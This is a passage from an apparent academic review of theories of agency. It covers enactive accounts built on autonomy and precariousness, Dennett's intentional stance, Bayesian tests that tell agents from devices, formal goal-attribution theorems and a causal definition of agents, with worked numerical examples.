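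Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, explain that a system can adapt internally, for example by bringing a new compound into its metabolism, or by moving somewhere better. They note that an autopoietic system could in theory manage without moving if its surroundings supplied everything it needed. Some bacteria that live inside other cells come close to this.

Stapleton and Froese use adaptivity to argue that a simple flock of birds is not an agent. In a well-known simulation, flocking results from three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' speed and stay near the centre. They argue that a flock exists when all three rules operate and not otherwise, which leaves it no room to regulate itself. This seems to overlook that a flock can be tight or ragged, and could in principle respond to becoming ragged. But they are right that the three rules alone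 don't suggest such a response.

### Precariousness and organisational autonomy

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) argue that the label "autopoietic enactivism" is misleading because later work extends the theory of autopoiesis and perhaps departs from it. One extension, organisational autonomy, drops the requirement that the system be made of chemicals or have a membrane.

In Barandiaran and colleagues' version, an autonomous system is a network in which every process depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. Each process would also run down or stop if isolated from the rest, a property called precariousness. If a cell's metabolism stops, for example, its membrane decays, and without the membrane the metabolism can't restart. The gears of a clock also depend on one another to turn, but they are still gears when the clock stops.

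Organisational autonomy is largely unrelated to the informational autonomy of Section 3. The jumping hour hand scored highly on informational autonomy, but it has no organisational autonomy because its movement does not help keep the hand in existence.

Barandiaran and colleagues also derive norms from precariousness. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a cell can fail to repair its membrane fast enough, so what it does can differ from what it ought to do to continue existing. Whether continuing to exist is enough to create an "ought" is disputed, but this difference doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the cell.

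### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues turn these ideas into three conditions for agency, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. The argument is that if an observer had to draw the boundary, that observer would also need a boundary, which a second observer would have to draw, and so on forever. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, because the regress would stop at a human being, who could then draw a boundary around a robot.

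The interactional asymmetry condition requires the system to be the source of its activity. One definition based on energy counts a movement as an action if the system gathers and channels the energy for it. This works for a cell that pumps out ions against their natural flow, and it excludes a cell that bursts as water floods in. But it fails for the gliding bird of Section 1. We could say that the bird's slight steering movements cause its flight, but then we would be using a notion of cause that isn't based on energy.

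Statistical influence fails for a different reason. Diving from a cliff into the sea is an action, unlike falling off it. But gravity and the air dominate both descents, so the two differ physically only for a split second at the edge. To detect that difference statistically, a researcher would need records of many nearly identical dives and falls.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry as modulation. They add a set of conditions, Q, to the equations for coupled systems from Section 1, and then a third equation:

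dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) during a period T, where p is part of Q

Q contains everything that shapes how the system and its environment affect each other, including gravity and the position of the cliff edge. The first two equations treat system and environment alike, but the third is asymmetric because it describes the system changing p, one of the conditions of its coupling, for a limited time.

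For the diver, let p be 1 while the ground supports them and 0 when it doesn't. If h is their height and g is gravity, then ignoring the air and any upward push from the jump:

h″ = −g(1 − p)

While the diver stands at the edge, p is 1, so their height doesn't change. When their muscles move them off the edge, p becomes 0 and the diver falls ten metres in 1.4 seconds. Someone blown off the same cliff by a gust of wind also takes 1.4 seconds to fall, because the same equation applies once p is 0. The difference is that the diver's own state S changed p in the first case and the wind changed it in the second.

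The period T matters because the diver controls p only until they leave the edge. Context also matters, since the same muscle movements a few metres back from the edge would produce only a hop. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow the environment to change p occasionally, as the gust does. An agent is a system that changes p systematically and repeatedly.

The normativity condition requires the system to modulate its coupling according to its own norms. This excludes movements that come from within but aren't directed at anything, and systems that only satisfy a standard set from outside, such as Beer's circle-catching agent, whose standard was a scoring rule. That agent also fails the individuality condition, because its neurons and body would continue to exist in the simulation whether or not it caught anything.

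The full definition combines the three conditions. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is an autonomous network of interdependent, precarious processes. Its environment consists of the outside processes that can affect it and that it affects, and S depends on conditions that in turn depend on this environment.
2. S modulates the coupling adaptively. This means that S alters the constraints on the coupling and that the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

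Read literally, the first clause excludes the sun from a plant's environment, because the plant doesn't affect the sun, although it does affect the light that reaches its leaves. The phrase "for a particular coupling" matters more because it lets the same organism be an agent in one exchange and not in another.

### Five test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
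|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium moving up a food gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gas has no boundary except the walls of its container. In passive osmosis, water crosses a cell's membrane because of a difference in concentration. The cell does nothing to bring this about, though the result may be what it needs. A tremor originates in the person's own body but serves no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother gets the warmth it needs, but the mother does the warming. The same kitten could be an agent a minute later if it crawled towards her.

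Barandiaran and colleagues say the tremor meets the asymmetry condition because the person is its energetic and dynamic source. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that supplying the energy is not what makes something an action. A better reason would be that the tremor depends on the person's own state.

The bacterium is the model agent, but Barandiaran and colleagues specify that its movement must depend on its metabolism, so that how well it is feeding itself affects how it swims. Much of the movement of *E. coli* doesn't meet this condition. Its receptors detect certain chemicals directly, and in the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that it swims towards some substances it can't digest. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify useful behaviour, such as a reflex, that a mechanism produces independently of the rest of the organism. In a footnote, they argue that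 a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's state acts as an external constraint on the agent. By that standard, a bacterium with a fixed response to sugar might not be an agent. The wording of their definition is more lenient, because the response changes the bacterium's coupling to its environment and usually helps it survive.

The five cases show that the definition matches how people commonly use the word "agent". They are weaker evidence that the definition identifies a real kind of thing, because Barandiaran and colleagues drew the three conditions from that usage.

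### What an intervention would show

The argument from the diver and the faller works against observational statistics, but not against interventions. If we had a good enough model of one diver, we could change the signals to their muscles half a second before the jump, and they would stay on the cliff. If we did the same to the person in the gust, they would still fall unless they managed to grab something. This test doesn't need a large sample, and the gliding bird also passes it, because it would end up somewhere else if we held its wings still. Bertschinger and colleagues' causal measure of autonomy, from Section 3, also uses interventions, and the objections to energy and correlation don't apply to it.

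Intervening on the tremor would lead to the same result as the table, since changing the signals to the person's muscles would stop their hand from shaking. But passive osmosis is a problem for this test. If we removed the salt from inside the cell, less water would flow in, so the cell's state does affect the exchange. If we went by interventions on S, we would therefore have to put osmosis in the same category as the dive.

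The third equation avoids this result because the salt concentration is part of S and the permeability of the membrane is the parameter p. In passive osmosis p stays the same. But we could just as well include permeability in S, and the third equation would then become part of the first two. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be rewritten as ordinary variables. They concede that the modeller often chooses what counts as modulation, and say that a more principled account would be highly desirable.

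A more selective intervention might help. Suppose we poison the cell's metabolism but keep the concentrations on both sides of the membrane the same. Water continues to cross by osmosis, but ion pumps that need energy from metabolism stop. This separates what the cell's organisation does from what its ingredients would do anyway, without relying on a distinction between variables and parameters. We would still have to decide first which processes make up the organisation, so the test for asymmetry depends on an answer to the question of individuality.

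### Protocells, tornadoes and sieves

In a 2025 article, Barandiaran keeps the three conditions, renames the second "causal asymmetry", and explains how physical systems could come to meet them. The article opens with a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule but could set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing the same bodies there would take between a billion and a million billion joules. Barandiaran thinks this difference calls for an explanation in terms of reasons. But a large effect from a small cause isn't enough to distinguish agents, since a spark can burn down a forest.

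The rest of the article gives a better reason for singling out agents. Rocks and planetary systems persist without doing any work, because physical forces hold them together. Tornadoes and Bénard cells (the rolling patterns that form in a layer of liquid heated from below) persist only while energy flows through them. Their overall pattern helps to sustain itself, which gives them a rudimentary identity. But a tornado can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes. It also has no parts with different jobs, because its molecules all contribute in much the same way.

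Chemistry makes different jobs possible, because molecules of different shapes take part in different reactions. Barandiaran's example is a simplified protocell, a possible forerunner of living cells, with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is the membrane material. Each time a molecule of A goes round the cycle, it uses one molecule of food, adds one molecule to the membrane and becomes two molecules of A. The cycle must produce M quickly enough to replace decayed membrane. The membrane must let in food slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst, but quickly enough to keep the cycle going. Each part must therefore work at a certain rate for the others to continue. The protocell begins to act when it adjusts what passes through its membrane, and swimming towards food is a more recognisable action.

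Barandiaran also adopts a test for goal-directedness from the philosopher Denis Walsh. In a mechanism the effect depends on the cause, whereas in a goal-directed system the means depend on the goal, so the means change when the circumstances change and the goal stays the same. The heater of Section 1 passes this test, because it halved its output when the air outside became warmer. Barandiaran would have to answer that the heater's organisation doesn't produce or sustain the heater. That is a reason to deny that the goal is the heater's own, but it isn't part of Walsh's test.

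Barandiaran uses the example of a sieve to argue that agency is more than a convenient shorthand for physics. The size of the holes explains much more about which grains of flour will pass through than the path of each grain does. In a living thing, the organisation does the selecting, and it is made of the processes it selects, so an explanation can't leave the organisation out.

Barandiaran suggests that if we ignored an agent's organisation and goals, we would have to simulate the whole universe to predict its next move. This is a good argument for including organisation, but defenders of the dynamical view already include it. Beer explained the circle-catcher by the particular connections between its neurons, which is the kind of detail Barandiaran asks for, and predicted new behaviour without mentioning a goal. Beer's results suggest that organisation can be enough for prediction. The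 enactive case for goals therefore depends less on prediction than on the claim that a precarious system can fail.

### Where enactive and informational accounts part

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's idea of semantic information is close to Weber and Varela's idea of meaning. On both accounts, sucrose matters to a bacterium because it affects whether the bacterium survives. Both accounts also explain why a hurricane is not much of an agent, even though it keeps itself going.

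They treat the simulated food-avoider of Section 3 differently. Although it has as much semantic information as the food-seeker, on the enactive definition it isn't an agent when it retreats from food, because the retreat doesn't help to maintain it. But this result assumes that the simulated creature is a self-maintaining network, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert didn't build one. Their creature has a rule that determines when it dies, but no processes that produce it. An enactivist should therefore deny that either the avoider or the seeker is an agent, however much semantic information they have.

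The disagreement is therefore about whether viability is enough for agency or whether it has to result from the system's own organisation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure does not specify how a system keeps itself in existence, which enactivists treat as the main question. The enactive answer excludes systems that the measure might count as agents, but it requires much more knowledge of a system's internal workings.

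The two approaches also differ in that semantic information is calculated for a collection of similar systems, while Barandiaran and colleagues attribute agency to an individual system, such as a particular cell. Their view is closer to how we normally think of agents, but nobody has quantified it. They hoped for a definition that someone could apply almost automatically to an unlabelled set of variables, but acknowledged that theirs was not yet ready for this.

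Neither account settles where an agent ends and its environment begins. A person who wears an artificial pancreas depends on the device, and the device runs down unless the wearer charges it. The device therefore seems to be part of the person under the enactive rule for which processes belong to a network. Barandiaran and colleagues ask more generally whether tools and other surroundings that depend on an agent should count as part of it, but they don't answer the question.

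### Habits that sustain themselves

Because organisational autonomy doesn't require chemistry, something other than a body might have it. Enactivists have mostly considered habits. People walk on a path across a field because it is there, and their walking keeps it there. Similarly, performing a habit might strengthen the conditions that lead someone to perform it again, and the habit would fade if they stopped. Sensorimotor autonomy is this kind of self-maintenance in patterns of sensing and moving.

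A habit would then have norms of its own, since some circumstances help it continue and others break it. These norms can conflict with the body's. Smoking, for example, sustains itself as a habit while it damages the smoker's lungs. If we based norms only on metabolism, we would have to call the behaviour a failure, but if habits have norms too, we can say that it serves the habit and harms the organism. But one person may then contain many self-maintaining systems, and we need some way to decide which of them is acting.

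In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the 2009 definition to a computer model of such habits. The model connects the sensors and motors of a simple simulated robot to an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium", which works like the path across the field. As the robot moves, the medium records what its sensors and motors were doing and how they were changing. When the robot later nears a recorded state, the medium makes its motors change as they did before. A record grows stronger when the robot returns to that state and fades when it doesn't.

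Suppose a record loses one unit of strength every second and gains ten whenever the robot returns to it. A movement that repeats every eight seconds gains a net two units each time and lasts, while one that repeats every twelve seconds loses two and eventually disappears. The medium contains no description of a task, and the robot's body and surroundings, as well as the records, affect which movements last. If someone moved a light that the robot had been circling, the old movement might no longer lead back to its starting point.

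Egbert argues that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their own viability. If so, something without a metabolism can meet at least part of the definition. The individual is the pattern of activity rather than the robot, because the pattern would disappear if the robot stopped repeating it, while the robot's body doesn't depend on what the robot does.

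Egbert then compares this adaptation with the two kinds of bacterial movement, one that depends on metabolism and one that doesn't. The comparison matters because a habit could survive a change in two ways. It might respond to its own weakening by correcting it, as Di Paolo's adaptive cell responds to falling salt. Or the medium might strengthen whichever variation of the movement happened to repeat in the new surroundings, and the habit would then last much as a structure does in Maturana's natural drift.

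## The interpretive view that goals belong to the best description of behaviour

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) argues that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires, then it really has them, and that there is nothing more to having them. Enactivists instead look for an organism's goals in how it maintains itself.

### Three ways to predict

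Dennett distinguished three strategies for prediction, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this informally when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. We expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To predict what the clock will do if somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to go back to the physical stance.

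The intentional stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. We first work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation. Dennett's rule is to credit it with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a mistake by a usually reliable friend. We then work out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as survival and food, and predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if its beliefs were true. In chess, for example, a player usually has many legal moves but only a few good ones, so assuming that an opponent wants to win rules out most moves.

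The intentional stance works on people and most other mammals, and to some extent on clams, which stay shut until they seem convinced that danger has passed. It even works a little on lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as wanting the best path to the ground. It gives us no new predictive power, however, when applied to a lectern, another of Dennett's examples. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

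A marble in a bowl is a slightly harder case. Saying that it "wants to be at the bottom" correctly predicts where it will end up from any starting point, but so does knowing that things roll downhill. We still need its equation of motion to predict where it will be after an hour.

This criterion seems to depend on how much the observer knows. A being that could calculate the path of every atom would not need the intentional stance, even to predict people. Dennett replies that such a being would miss real patterns in what people do (Section 8 examines this defence). He also accepts that two different interpretations of a person might predict equally well, and holds that there would then be no further fact about which set of beliefs the person really has.

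### Why a thermostat is a borderline case

We can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, but we can predict it just as easily by saying that its switch closes below 20 degrees. Dennett treats it as the most minimal kind of intentional system, because its supposed beliefs are hardly about anything in particular. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to a float and a pump, or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. Nothing inside the mechanism would have to change, so we have little reason to say its states are about heat.

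Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the weather stripping. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything but heating a room, and fewer interpretations of its states fit. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real representation of the world begins between the simple thermostat and a person.

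The thermostat's states fit many interpretations equally well, however clever the observer is. This is a better reason for calling it a borderline case than the fact that engineers don't need the intentional stance.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further requirement, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different things it senses. No single chemical explanation is likely to cover all these cases without also covering behaviour unrelated to food, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" covers exactly these cases. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, because the bending of one metal strip can explain every time the switch closes. Dennett's improved thermostat would come closer to meeting it, since it can keep a room warm by running the boiler, ordering fuel or dealing with a draught.

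Neither proposal includes a method for scoring descriptions. A longer description can usually fit behaviour more closely, so we need a way to weigh accuracy against simplicity to choose the best one.

### Device or agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares two kinds of description. A device description specifies how a system responds to its inputs. An agent description specifies what the system is trying to achieve and assumes that it usually chooses the best action for that purpose.

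A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent that wants to win than as a device specified by a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Orseau and colleagues explain that a thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions of it are about equally simple.

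Their formula is Bayes' rule, with both kinds of description starting at a probability of one half:

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

M(agent) is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed outputs, and M(device) is the same average for the device descriptions. Because of the averaging, a description that fits perfectly counts for little if it is one of trillions that could have fitted other outputs.

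Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. These have 24 combinations, so with four possible moves there are about 280 trillion fixed rules. The average also includes partly random rules. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, the device explanation gives each move a probability of one quarter. After the triangle has made the same move there five times out of five, that move's probability rises to two thirds.

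Treated as an agent, the triangle has one of four equally likely goals, each to reach a particular balloon. It knows the map and usually makes one of the best moves, with an unknown error rate. Suppose it makes 19 moves in a row, each of which is the only best move towards the magenta balloon. If its goal is to reach that balloon, this route has a probability of 1/20, averaged over all error rates. That goal has a probability of 1/4, so the agent explanation gives the route a probability of at least 1/80. If the triangle moved at random, the probability would be one in 275 billion.

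The table shows the results as negative log likelihoods, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities with the sign reversed. A lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
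| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the odds of being an agent are e raised to the power of 18.16 − 11.31, or about 944 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. The triangle didn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, the odds were still about 98,000 to 1 for an agent, because a simple reactive rule was unlikely to get there at all.

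The random triangle shows that the test can favour a poor explanation. Someone who gave every move a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either explanation. The odds favour a device only because the test has no third option.

The result also depends on which kinds of agent we consider. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The device explanation scored 64.49 and an agent that keeps one goal throughout scored 92.14, so the odds were about a trillion to 1 for a device. But people often change their minds, so Orseau and colleagues also tried agents that occasionally switch goals. These scored 30.30, which made the odds about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent on the same path.

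The grid has only four goals, but a general test would need a much larger set. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each description a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits when written as a computer program. But one possible device program is a route planner with a goal attached, which makes the same predictions as the corresponding agent description. If the planner takes 50 bits to write, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2⁵⁰ to 1, however long we watch.

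Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising device programs for computing time as well. But agent descriptions are not penalised for the computing time that planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. These adjustments are reasonable, but they make the result depend partly on how we choose to penalise the two kinds of description. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge.

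### A goal for every behaviour

With enough data, we could perhaps avoid some of these choices. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows a system's entire policy, the rule that gives its outputs, or their probabilities, for each possible history of inputs and outputs. The theorist wants to know whether the system behaves as if it had a goal.

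To decide whether a system can be described as having beliefs and a goal, the theorist looks for an imaginary environment that responds to the system's actions and occasionally registers a success, which the system can't see. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment. It represents both what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it supposedly wants, which is to make at least one success as likely as possible. It need not resemble the real surroundings. If no other policy would make a success more likely in that environment, the theorist may describe the system as having those beliefs and that goal.

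Every system can be described as pursuing some goal optimally. In an environment where success is impossible, all policies do equally well, so all are optimal. But we can't use this description to predict what the system will do. A description is more informative if the system's policy is the only optimal one, because we can then work out its behaviour from the goal.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that such a description exists exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness. Their construction therefore covers the jumping hour hand in Section 3. We can imagine an environment that gives the hand a three-in-four chance of success at every step, as long as it has always moved to the next position. If it ever does anything else, it can't succeed from then on.

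The real hour hand is certain to succeed eventually. A hand that made its first wrong move at the third step would have a (1/4)³ = 1/64 chance of not having succeeded by then, and it could not succeed afterwards. Any other deviation also carries some risk of permanent failure, so only the hour hand's actual policy is certain to succeed. The chance of success at each step has to be less than one, because if success were certain at the first step, nothing the hand did afterwards would matter and many policies would be equally good.

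The other half of the proof shows that a random policy can tie for best but can't be the only best policy. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for going left and going right, so one of the two must be at least as good as tossing the coin.

According to the theorem, the hour hand, the circling triangle and the wall-follower each have a goal that uniquely specifies their behaviour, but a bacterium such as *E. coli*, which changes direction by tumbling at random, has no such goal if its randomness is genuine. Being uniquely optimal for some goal is therefore a very poor test of agency.

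McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and point out that it challenges tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. The problem appears if we add a fifth goal to the grid, that of making exactly the 25 moves the circling triangle made. If all five goals are equally likely, the agent explanation gives those moves a probability of at least 1/5 × 1/26 = 1/130. The odds then change from 290 million to 1 in favour of a device to about 500,000 to 1 in favour of an agent.

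That seems like cheating, because we chose the goal after seeing the moves. There are 4²⁵ possible sequences of 25 moves, and each could be a goal. If we considered only these goals and weighted them equally, the agent explanation would do no better than guessing each move at random. It would score 34.66, and the odds would again favour a device by about 17 million to 1. So we can use behaviour to distinguish agents from devices only if we prefer some goals to others before we look, for example because they are simpler. Even a preference for simplicity might not exclude "go round in circles", which is a fairly simple goal. Another option, the causal approach of Section 7, is to ask how the policy would change if the system's actions had different effects.

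McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, which means doing as well as possible with limited memory or computing power. Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and the driver can't remember passing any. Always leaving and always continuing both fail. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of leaving at the second is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the single best policy for a driver without a memory, so the goal of leaving at the second exit uniquely specifies a random policy.

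Limits of this kind could also help explain the delays and mistakes of real agents, which an account of ideal behaviour leaves out. But they don't rule out the artificial goals. In the environment that punishes deviations from the hour hand's policy, that policy is better than all others, including those that need no more memory than a clock has. To exclude such goals, we would still need to count the complexity of the goal or of the imagined environment against the description. McGregor and colleagues say that their work is only a start, and that their framework can't yet be used to judge which of the permissible descriptions are better.

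### Reading beliefs from behaviour

McGregor and colleagues also ask how the attributed beliefs should change as a system acts and receives new inputs. If a policy is optimal now, the rest of it will be optimal later for an updated version of the same environment. The update follows Bayes' rule with the added assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet, whether or not it has.

Suppose a hiker in a valley needs to get one emergency message out and sends it without receiving confirmation. There is a 90% chance that the valley has a signal and the message got through. A second message from the valley would probably get through too, but only if the first one had. The hiker should therefore climb a ridge and try again from there, since that is the only action that could get the message out if the first attempt failed.

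Someone who saw only the climb might conclude that the hiker believed there was no signal in the valley. McGregor and colleagues' update gives the hiker this same belief. But they show that we could equally attribute an ordinary Bayesian belief that the valley probably has a signal, together with a goal under which a second success adds no value. The two descriptions imply exactly the same behaviour, so looking inside a system would help us know which beliefs it has.

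### Beliefs that its states could hold

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine whose inner state changes in response to inputs. An interpretation assigns to each inner state a belief about something hidden, in the form of a probability distribution. It also includes a model of how the hidden thing produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change according to Bayes' rule whenever the machine changes state. If the hidden thing stays fixed, this means:

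belief(h) in old state × P(input | h) = P(input) × belief(h) in new state

where h is any hypothesis about the hidden thing, and P(input) is how likely the machine supposedly thought the input was.

One of their machines keeps a running total of its two kinds of input, adding one for each input of the first kind and subtracting one for each of the second. Suppose the first kind is a sunny minute and the second a cloudy one, and that the sky is sunny three minutes out of four in a sunny region and one minute out of four in a cloudy region, independently from minute to minute. We can interpret a total of 0 as a 50% belief that the region is sunny, a total of 1 as 75% and a total of 2 as 90%. If the total is 2 and the next minute is cloudy, the total falls to 1. Bayes' rule reduces the belief from 90% to 75%, which is the belief we assigned to a total of 1, so the interpretation is consistent.

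Going only by behaviour, we could credit the motorised blind of Section 1, which copies the sky one minute late, with the same reasoning about the region. We would only have to suppose that its goal is to match the sky and that its opinion about the region never affects what it does. On that description, after ten sunny minutes the blind would consider a sunny region 59,049 times as likely as a cloudy one. After five cloudy minutes followed by five sunny ones, it would consider the two equally likely.

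But the blind is in the same state in both cases, because it has only two states and the last minute's sky alone determines which one it is in. One state can't represent both beliefs, so the interpretation is inconsistent. We can still interpret the blind as having a belief about whether the sky was sunny a minute ago. Consistency thus rules out beliefs that a machine can't store. Behaviour alone can't rule them out if they don't affect the outputs.

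Consistency doesn't require the beliefs to be true. The machine that keeps a running total would pass the test even if the weather came in long spells, since the interpretation depends only on how the machine works. Unlike Friston's theory in Section 4, this approach doesn't derive the beliefs from the system's real surroundings or assume a steady state.

More than one interpretation of a machine can also be consistent. If we suppose instead that the sky is sunny 60% of the time in one region and 40% in the other, a total of 1 represents a belief of 60% and a total of 2 a belief of 69%. This interpretation is consistent too, and we couldn't find out which one is right by studying the machine's workings. If a machine receives an input that it supposedly considered impossible, it may move to any state and still be consistent, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after such an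 input.

In another respect, the test is too strict. If the same input can take a machine from one state to either of two others, both of those states must represent the same belief, unless the machine is interpreted as having considered that input impossible. Virgo and colleagues show that if every state can follow every other state whatever the input, however improbably, all the states must represent the same belief. A running total with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other value would therefore represent the same belief at every value. Real cells are noisy, so this version of the test might exclude most of the organisms we want to understand. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, but leave those to later work.

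### Adding goals to beliefs

A machine that only updates its beliefs has no goal. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add one by using a standard kind of decision problem, a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a problem, an agent can't see the state of the world directly but receives information about it, and its actions earn rewards and may change the world. Biehl and Virgo interpret a machine as solving the problem if its beliefs update consistently and its output in every state is the best action given the belief in that state:

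output(state) = best action given belief(state)

Suppose the weather machine also guesses which region it is in, and we interpret its goal as guessing correctly as often as possible. That interpretation fits if the machine guesses "sunny" when its total is positive and "cloudy" when it is negative, but it doesn't fit if the machine guesses "sunny" for even totals and "cloudy" for odd ones. At a total of 1, the machine would be 75% confident that the region was sunny and would still guess "cloudy". Its beliefs would be as consistent as before, but it wouldn't be acting on them to pursue that goal.

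Biehl and Virgo show that the definition also applies to a harder problem, in which the machine's actions change the hidden state. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability it assigns to one of the two possible hidden states. It produces one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. An existing solution to the problem shows that these are the best actions.

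Biehl and Virgo ask whether a particular set of beliefs and goals fits the machine's workings, whereas Dennett asks whether talk of beliefs and goals improves our predictions. They assume that we already know how the machine works, which they admit is a strong assumption. Their approach avoids the problem of failure from Section 1. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole can be doing the best thing according to its beliefs even if no mouse ever appears, so its goal doesn't depend on what actually happens.

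However, if we are free to attribute false beliefs, the same behaviour can fit opposite goals. When the simulated food-avoider of Section 3 has a record of food at one end of its world, it goes to the other end. We could say that it believes the record and wants to avoid food, but we could equally say that it wants food and believes the food is at the end opposite to the one recorded. Examining its internal record doesn't settle the question, because the record means something different under each interpretation.

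McGregor and colleagues point out that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing the beliefs behind them, or beliefs without knowing the preferences. Virgo and colleagues suggest that we might use the wider context to choose between interpretations that fit a machine's workings equally well. For instance, we might discover that a designer intended one of them, or that evolution selected for it.

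## The causal view that agents would act differently if their actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a rock that blocks a pipe with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to hold back the water, so its behaviour alone could suggest that it wants the water to stop. In a wider pipe, the rock would stay the same and the water would run past it. The firm would change its price if it knew that customers had started caring more about price.

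They generalise from the firm and define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. As in the firm's case, the system must know about the change. If someone secretly swaps the wires of a light switch, the owner will press it the wrong way the first time, but this does not show that the owner has no goals. The definition therefore concerns what a system does once it has had a chance to find out about the change.

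### Adding mechanisms to a causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second even if everything else stayed fixed. Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese at one end:

direction chosen → position → cheese

The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips to the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have the same graph, because its direction also affects whether it reaches the cheese. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with another that represents its mechanism, meaning how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, for the cheese it is how often the cheese is on the right, and for the direction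 it is the mouse's decision rule.

We can then find out whether changing one mechanism changes another. With the original settings, a mouse that goes right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If we put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, going left works 70% of the time. Going left is also best if we leave the cheese alone but make the mouse slip to the wrong side three times out of four. If we make both changes, going right is best again. The clockwork mouse will go right under all four settings, but a mouse that gets enough practice under each will go right, left, left and right, so its decision rule depends on the other two mechanisms.

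Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents in a system:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, and hold everything else fixed. Change one and draw an arrow to the other if it responds.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, remove the downstream effects of the variable at the start of the arrow. For example, we could hand out cheese at random wherever the mouse ended up. The mouse would then stop adapting to how slippery the floor was, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese.
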